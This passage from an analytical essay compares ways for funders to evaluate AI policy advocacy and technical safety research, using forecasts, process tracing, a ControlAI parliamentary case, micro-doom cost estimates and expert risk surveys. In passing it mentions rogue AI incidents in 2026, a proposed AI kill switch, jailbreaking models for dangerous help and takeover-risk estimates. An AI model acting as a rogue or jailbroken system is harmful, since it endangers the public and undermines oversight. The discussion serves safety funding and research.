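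The calculation treats the three pieces of evidence as independent. If the aide and the group's director both describe the same meeting, their accounts count as one piece. The result is not very sensitive to the exact percentages. Raising the chance of a coincidental mistake from 1% to 5% would still leave the claim 87% likely. *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice*, a 2023 paper from the Institute of Development Studies that compares three versions of the method, recommends combining evidence tests with rubrics to structure the evaluator's judgement. It also finds few practical examples to learn from. Punton and Welle discuss two early ones, on Oxfam's campaign for universal health care in Ghana and on the effect of a hunger index on policy in Tanzania.

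The 97% applies only to who supplied the words. Testing whether the bill would have had a similar clause anyway requires other evidence, such as whether the aide had already received similar text from someone else. Searching emails will not show whether keeping logs prevents accidents.

Process tracing works much better for people who were close to the decision. The head of 1Day Sooner, a health advocacy group, felt fairly confident about the effect of an earlier campaign on kidney donation because he had seen some of the government's text before its release. But when his group pressed the World Health Organization to approve a malaria vaccine faster, the approval came a few weeks earlier than he expected, and he couldn't tell whether the pressure had helped. A reader with policy experience advised him to give proposals distinctive names, because if a government later uses the name, the group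 has near-conclusive evidence of its influence.

### Forecasts before the grant

Evidence collected afterwards is vulnerable to hindsight bias, since a law that has passed soon seems to have been inevitable. A funder can guard against this by writing down predictions before making a grant, much as the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments had to commit to their reasons before training. Longview Philanthropy says on its website that its recommendations include quantitative predictions of key outcomes, with probabilities.

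A common way to mark such predictions is the Brier score,

score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a grantmaker gives a 60% chance that a legislator will introduce the group's bill, 30% that a committee will approve it and 10% that it will become law within two years. The legislator introduces the bill and it then dies in committee. The score is (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.09. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

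The score mainly measures the grantmaker's judgement, but it also helps the group. If the group knows its funder gave the bill a 10% chance of passing, it knows that failure won't count heavily against it.

Grantmakers can improve their forecasting scores by asking easy questions. For example, a grantmaker who predicts a 95% chance that a think tank will publish its annual report will score very well. Having a second forecaster answer the same questions makes this easier to spot, because both will get nearly the same score.

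Forecasts of rare successes are hard to check, such as the small chances Green-Lowe claimed for his ambitious bills. Forecasts also don't measure counterfactual impact, because the funder sees only what happens with the grant. Forecasts for rejected applicants would help a little by showing how often groups succeed without the funder's money. Green-Lowe couldn't tell whether Longview makes any.

### Judging organisations and whole portfolios

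In the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Teles and Schmitt advise funders to focus much less on individual campaigns. They recommend betting on a wide range of organisations and strategies, and judging the return on the whole portfolio over the longest practical time horizon. They would evaluate advocates more than acts of advocacy. In their view, a good organisation notices political changes early, understands its opponents and drops tactics that have stopped working.

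Funders can learn who does good work and whom policymakers take seriously by asking members of a policy network, who usually know. But competitors for the same funding may judge each other too harshly, friends may be too generous, and everyone has reason to exaggerate their own importance. Funders can also mistake a strength for a weakness. For example, an organisation that keeps losing young staff to more prominent ones may be training people for the whole field.

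In a 2023 interview with the consultancy Firetail, published as *A shield not a sword*, Teles illustrated the role of luck by comparing advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and a spin every day. The advocate's preparation is the bullet, but the outcome depends almost entirely on the spin. Taken literally, this gives one campaign about a 17% chance of succeeding within ten years, and 20 independent campaigns a 97% chance of at least one success. A funder could learn something from ten years of results across such a portfolio, but almost nothing from ten years of a single grant.

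AI policy groups' results aren't independent of one another, because the groups face the same Congress and react to the same incidents. One frightening event can make a funder's whole portfolio look successful. Teles and Schmitt want funders to find out whether they are beating the average return, but nobody has calculated an average for AI policy. Ten years is also a very long time to wait for results when AI is changing so quickly.

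The evidence for trusting skilled judges is also thin. Teles and Schmitt cite conservative American foundations whose staff spent their time reading what grantees wrote and didn't demand metrics. They say politics has repeatedly vindicated this approach, but they don't compare these foundations with ones that worked differently. Grantmakers rarely get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein think skilled judgement needs.

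Professional evaluators replied to the original article within days. Devlin-Foltz agreed that evaluation can rarely show precisely who caused a change, but said it can help advocates learn and improve. Coffman and Beer objected that the article had overlooked a decade of new tools. Lisa Ranghelli, of a group that monitors American philanthropy, pointed to studies of advocacy in 13 states that had already judged sets of organisations over five years and checked the organisations' claims with policymakers. *Assessing Advocacy*, published later in the same magazine, argued that funders could make real progress by comparing projects against a list of factors crucial to success.

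The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ranghelli's studies are portfolio evaluations, and Schmitt said in 2023 that the evaluation field had absorbed some of his and Teles's concerns. Teles added that he was not "a complete measurement nihilist". He approves of organisations measuring their own work to improve it, but worries that the measurements become an audit once a donor starts looking at them.

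### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, which wants to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people, has published more information by which to evaluate its work than most AI policy groups. An impact report it published in March 2026 covers the 14 months to January and lists more than 200 parliamentarians briefed, over 110 British lawmakers who support the campaign, two debates in the House of Lords, 18 media pieces and more than 160,000 messages from constituents to lawmakers in Britain and the United States. The group concludes that it has "proven" that its approach works.

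*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a later evaluation by lgonza and a co-author, goes further by examining whether such numbers are unusual. Its authors disclose that they belong to a volunteer community that some ControlAI staff founded and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft.

They use one interim outcome, the number of lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement, and compare it with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the lawmakers who met its staff without already being supporters went on to sign. Four of the campaigns can be compared fairly directly, and the last column here follows from the evaluators' own staffing estimates:

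| Campaign | Lawmakers | Period | Per year | Staff working on lawmakers | Lawmakers per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

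ControlAI was clearly fast, especially for a group that started with no contacts and an unfamiliar issue. It is less certain that it was more efficient than Zero Hour, because that depends on whether Zero Hour had one or two people on the job. The comparison also uses ControlAI's first 16 months but more than five years of Zero Hour, and a campaign may well slow down once it has signed up the easiest supporters.

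The meaning of a signature also varies between campaigns. Big Ask supporters only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion, which is a very small commitment for an MP. The evaluators consider ControlAI's request more demanding. Its statement says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but its only policy request is that Britain deliver on an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. A Labour MP could sign it without opposing the government, and signing doesn't necessarily mean supporting a ban.

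The evaluators acknowledge that signatures are not policy, that some lawmakers might have reached the same views anyway, and that they can't separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people using it. They also consider the opposition, which Teles and Schmitt complained most tools neglect. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers on AI over roughly the same period, while ControlAI had about one. But their conclusion that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction doesn't follow, because they give no budget for the campaign and compare it only with other British campaigns on other subjects.

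ControlAI's best evidence of influence on policy was NC12, an amendment that the Labour MP Alex Sobel wrote with its input and put forward in March 2026 with 11 co-sponsors. It would have changed a government cybersecurity bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. By September a group of peers was also asking for similar emergency powers (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*), but the government refused (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). Days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, which the government also rejected (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

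Then, on 19 October, the government proposed its own AI amendment to the same cybersecurity bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

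ControlAI could plausibly claim some credit for this. In process tracing, the claim would first have to pass a "hoop test": it fails if the officials who drafted the clause didn't know about NC12. They probably did know, since NC12 was a public amendment to their own bill, so passing this test proves little. A dated internal paper proposing the clause as an answer to NC12's supporters would be much stronger evidence, close to a "smoking gun". The obvious rival explanation is the series of rogue AI incidents in 2026, which might have led to the same clause even if ControlAI had never existed.

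### Which method for which decision

People running a campaign need information within weeks, and interim outcomes are the only one of these measures available that soon. An interim outcome is useful if it would change the plan. For example, if three aides object to the same definition, the advocate can rewrite it before the next meeting. Teles's worry about audits suggests that a group should keep most of these figures to itself, because staff have a reason to record fewer failed meetings if they know a funder will see every one.

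A funder deciding whether to renew a grant will learn more from forecasts made at the start of the grant and from carefully tracing the group's role in the one or two changes it considers its best. Tracing everything would cost too much, and a group that can't support its strongest claim is unlikely to do better with the others. A rubric helps when there are many applicants to compare. If there are no visible results, as is often the case after two years, the funder has to judge the quality of the organisation instead, and should ask its rivals and officials as well as its friends.

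Choosing between policy work and technical research is harder. The most relevant evidence is a portfolio's record over many years, along with forecasts that the same people have made about both kinds of grant. But none of the methods in this section shows how to weigh the laws and amendments that a policy portfolio produces against the techniques and test results that a technical one produces.

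## Putting both kinds of work on one scale

People fund both new laws and new training methods to make a catastrophe less likely. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund suggested to Green-Lowe that funders could compare all AI safety projects by how many micro-dooms they avert. A micro-doom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe, so a project that lowers the probability by 0.01 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.99%, averts 100 of them. Dividing the number averted by the project's cost gives a measure of value for money that applies to both lobbying and laboratory research.

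None of the funders Green-Lowe dealt with told him how many micro-dooms they expected his group to avert. When Green-Lowe raised the idea again in 2025, the manager had changed his mind and thought cost-effectiveness was very difficult to estimate correctly, so funders mostly had to make their best qualitative guess. The manager believed most grantmakers agreed.

Green-Lowe accepted that accurate estimates were hard but thought rough ones would still help. He argued that a funder who is honest about the margin of error should be able to tell a grant that averts ten micro-dooms from one that averts a thousand. Grantmakers who can't do this, in his view, don't know enough to choose between individual grants and may as well fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which he thought was advocacy. The last step is weak, because someone who can't estimate a grant's effect to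 within a factor of ten will probably have trouble ranking whole categories too.

### Two chains of guesses

Suppose a technical team and a policy group each ask for $1 million. To estimate how many micro-dooms each would avert, a funder multiplies together the chance that each step succeeds, the reduction in risk if they all succeed, and one million. All the figures here are invented.

| Technical project | Does anyone find out? | Policy project | Does anyone find out? |
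|---|---|---|---|
| The finding holds up: 0.5 | Yes, when others repeat the experiment | The bill passes: 0.1 | Yes, the same day |
| A developer adopts it: 0.2 | The developer knows, outsiders sometimes do | The group was decisive: 0.1 | Partly, from drafts and interviews |
| It works on much stronger models: 0.3 | Partly, once those models exist and where testing is safe | Companies comply: 0.5 | Partly, from inspections and incident reports |
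| Risk then falls by 1 point | No | Risk then falls by 2 points | No |
| **300 micro-dooms** | | **100 micro-dooms** | |

Which project ranks higher depends on how much the law would cut the risk, which neither side ever observes. If the cut is 2 points, the technical project looks three times as good. At 6 points the two are equal, and at 10 points the policy project averts 500 micro-dooms and is the better of the two.

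The problem remains even if the funder can observe the other steps. Suppose every one of them succeeds, so the finding works on stronger models at a company that adopted it, and the group gets its bill passed and companies obey it. The estimates rise to 10,000 micro-dooms for the research project and 20,000 for the policy project, which are only the two guesses about risk. The policy project is now ahead, although the funder has learned nothing about how much either project reduces the risk.

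The two chains also aren't equally strict. The policy group gets credit only if it was decisive, while the technical team gets full credit even if a rival was about to publish the same finding. If there is a 70% chance that someone else would have found it in time, the technical estimate falls from 300 to 90. Each extra step makes the product smaller, so a funder could easily bias the comparison by accident by including a step in one chain and omitting it from the other.

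A product of probabilities also cannot be negative, so it leaves out any harm the work might do. A law might lock in flawed rules, and a safety method might help a company release a more dangerous model sooner. The funder has to estimate such harms separately and subtract them.

### How wide a real estimate is

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026) includes an estimate of this kind for technical safety research. Sempere had written it some years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive. He guessed that the AI safety community had reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, and estimated that 300 to 10,000 people had worked in it for 3 to 7 years, at an annual cost of $70,000 to $150,000 each. His result was a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per 0.01% of risk reduced, or about $18,000 to $12.5 million per micro-doom.

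The invented projects cost about $3,300 and $10,000 per micro-doom, so both are cheaper than the most optimistic end of his range. The invented chances are probably too generous.

Sempere's range spans a factor of nearly 700, mostly because of the guess about how much risk the community had removed, the one input that nobody can count. He also suggests that funders should be eager to pay about $54,000 per micro-doom, because at that price the field's money could eliminate the whole risk. He thinks they should be very suspicious of any price above about $30 million, a threshold he derives from an imaginary project employing tens of millions of people for years. His estimate for technical research runs from below the first threshold to less than half the second. This comparison helps to rule out absurdly expensive projects, but it is too imprecise to show whether technical research is a bargain.

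He recommends direct estimates of risk reduction only tentatively, and prefers to estimate intermediate outputs, such as research insights, and to check for obvious waste. He advises against rubrics like the ones Green-Lowe wanted, since a project with twice the points may not be worth twice as much. But he concedes that anyone who wants to trade one kind of output against another needs to judge their relative value or estimate the risk directly. A funder who has counted ten research insights and three meetings with ministers still has to decide how to compare them.

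### What climate funders do

Climate funders also have to choose between projects whose effects may take decades to appear. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, supports advocacy for clean energy. Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023), in *How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy*, break such a grant into four uncertain steps. Another donor might have paid for the work anyway, and the chance that the grant makes a difference could be 20% or 60%, a threefold range. The other three steps are whether the work changes policy, whether the policy achieves its aim at home, and whether it has effects worldwide. Each is uncertain by at least a factor of ten, so

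3 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 3,000

This compares the case where every step turns out as well as possible with the case where every step turns out as badly as possible. Independent guesses rarely all err in the same direction. If each range covers the middle 90% of plausible values, and the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical when expressed as ratios, the combined 90% range is

e^√((ln 3)² + 3 × (ln 10)²) ≈ 63

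A 60-fold range is much narrower than a 3,000-fold one but still too wide to show whether a grant is worth its cost.

Ackva and colleagues reply that a funder doesn't need to know the absolute value of a grant to choose between two of them. If both grants depend on the same uncertain step in the same way, that step cancels:

(shared steps × A's own steps) / (shared steps × B's own steps) = A's own steps / B's own steps

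They illustrate this with two imaginary groups, one promoting carbon removal in Europe and the other advanced geothermal energy in the United States. Nobody knows whether advocacy multiplies the value of a donation by 5 or by 20, but the same multiplier applies to both groups. They also compare the groups on features such as technology, region and how likely other donors are to step in. The geothermal group averages 123 on their scale, compared with 3.7 for the carbon removal group, and scores higher in 91% of the simulations.

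That 91% comes from their model, and nobody has checked it against the outcomes of real grants. One input alone, the comparison of the two technologies, favours geothermal in over 90% of simulations. If the cost estimates behind that comparison are wrong, the other features may not be enough to correct the ranking.

In AI, the method works best for comparing similar projects. If two groups are campaigning for the same bill, its chance of passing, companies' compliance and the effect on risk are much the same for both, so the funder can concentrate on which group is more likely to be decisive. A technical project and a policy project share far fewer steps. If the funder's estimate of each project's effect on risk is uncertain by a factor of 100, and the errors are independent, the ratio between the two estimates is uncertain by a factor of about 670.

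If the funder expresses each project's risk reduction as a fraction of the existing risk, the size of that risk no longer affects the ranking, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can agree on which project is better.

Other shared uncertainties affect the two estimates in opposite directions. The more AI companies are willing to spend on safety, the more likely they are to adopt a good technical finding, and the less a law adds. A funder who misjudges that willingness will therefore overrate one project and underrate the other.

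Ackva and colleagues call a climate solution "hedgy" if it does especially well in the futures where help is most valuable. By analogy, policy work can hedge against reluctant companies, and technical work can hedge against governments that fail to act. That is a reason to fund some of each even when one has the higher estimated value.

### Asking experts about the risk itself

Another approach is to ask many experts how much a set of measures would lower the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, those with relevant expertise estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took additional measures, and if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

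With such efforts, the average estimate for AI misalignment fell by 8 percentage points to 9%. For dangerous capabilities it fell from 21.5% to 12%, and for competition between developers from 16.6% to 7%.

The misalignment figure would be 80,000 micro-dooms if every catastrophe counted as doom, but Saeri and colleagues set a much lower threshold for catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They also described the measures in a single sentence, to avoid anchoring people on figures whose meaning would be unclear, and acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. The estimates include no costs and combine what companies and governments would do, so they can't show whether another dollar should go to research or to advocacy. Larger falls in risk may also partly reflect higher starting points, since a risk of 20% has more room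 to fall than one of 10%.

### Forecasts that depend on a law or a result

Forecasters can be more specific. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked about an epidemic in 2028 that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000. They questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with excellent records. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

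| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and a law on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards would make it harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together they lower the forecast probability by 0.85 percentage points. This figure is much closer to a common scale than the survey of 272 experts, because the event, the year and the measures are all specified. But it covers both measures together, so a funder would also need forecasts for each measure alone to divide it between technical work and policy work.

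The condition can also be a technical result. The nonprofit Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the three main tasks. In the trial, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI.

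After learning this, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate was 0.7% for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without.

These forecasts put a technical finding on the same scale as a law, but a lower estimate means something different in each case. A law that lowers the estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% is supposed to make the world safer, whereas the trial lowered it by showing that the danger was smaller than people had thought. A trial reduces the risk only if someone acts on the result, for example by moving money to a more serious problem or, if the result is worrying, by tightening safeguards. Much of the benefit of this kind of technical work may therefore come through policy decisions.

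The forecasters also disagreed widely. Before the trial's results came out, the middle half of their estimates for a major outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A perfect safeguard could therefore remove at most 50 chances in a million by the lowest of these estimates and 10,000 by the highest. Forecasters have erred in both directions. They expected too much of AI in the laboratory trial, but most participants in the study by Williams and colleagues thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, and OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

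Forecasts that depend on whether a law passes can also mislead, because governments may pass strict laws mainly when the danger is already high. Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or dangerous, with a 4% risk. A law would halve the risk in either case, but it has a 10% chance of passing in the calm world and an 80% chance in the dangerous one. The risk is then about 1.8% if the law passes and about 1.5% if it doesn't. A funder who compared only these two forecasts would wrongly conclude that the law increases the risk. Forecasters can avoid this error by estimating the risk in the same world with and without the law, but nobody can score both estimates because only one of the two cases will happen.

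### Changes in what developers do

Policy work and technical safety research both reduce risk mostly by changing how AI companies behave, and some of those changes are documented. For example, technical research led Anthropic to stop training its models on near-copies of its own tests, and California's SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers.

A funder could put such changes on one scale by rating the companies, as SaferAI does for risk management. A research team that made a good practice cheaper and a policy group that made it compulsory could both raise a company's score, and an outsider could check that the practice had changed.

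This is probably the most practical of the substitutes, since evidence can be available within a year or two and nobody has to guess the probability of doom. But it doesn't show how much safer anyone would be if Anthropic's score rose from 35% to the 59% that existing practices would receive. Research that might produce a much better practice also adds nothing to the score until a developer adopts the practice. And the score can rise for reasons unrelated to either project, such as a frightening incident.

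Companies may also adjust in ways that a list of their practices doesn't show. Suppose a company spends only as much on safety as its customers and regulators demand. If outside researchers give it a cheaper way to meet that demand, it may cut its own safety budget and end up no safer. Advocacy that raises the demand, or research that makes a much higher standard possible, would have a more lasting effect.

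Some improvements need both kinds of work. Suppose companies test 30% of their new models for a dangerous ability, and the test detects it 20% of the time. They then catch 6% of the dangerous models. A law could raise the share they test to 90%, and better research could raise the detection rate to 60%:

| | Current test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| **No law** | 6% | 18% |
| **Law** | 18% | 54% |

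Either project alone adds 12 percentage points, but together they add 48. A funder who evaluates each as if the other won't happen will expect a total gain of 24 points and may reject both. If the funder instead assumes in each case that the other will succeed, each project seems to add 36 points, for a total of 72. This is the same double counting that occurs when several groups each claim credit for the same law. To avoid both mistakes, the funder has to estimate the value of both projects together.

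Larger estimates of what politics could achieve involve the same combination. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the chance of an AI takeover at 7% if governments reach a strong international agreement and slow development down. His tentative figure was about 45% for something like the situation at the time, with a small team at each company working on safety. He now expects a smaller reduction from an agreement. Part of the benefit would come from the extra time an agreement gives researchers to develop safety methods and companies to apply them. That part depends on how much the researchers achieve with the time, so a funder can't credit it to the agreement alone.
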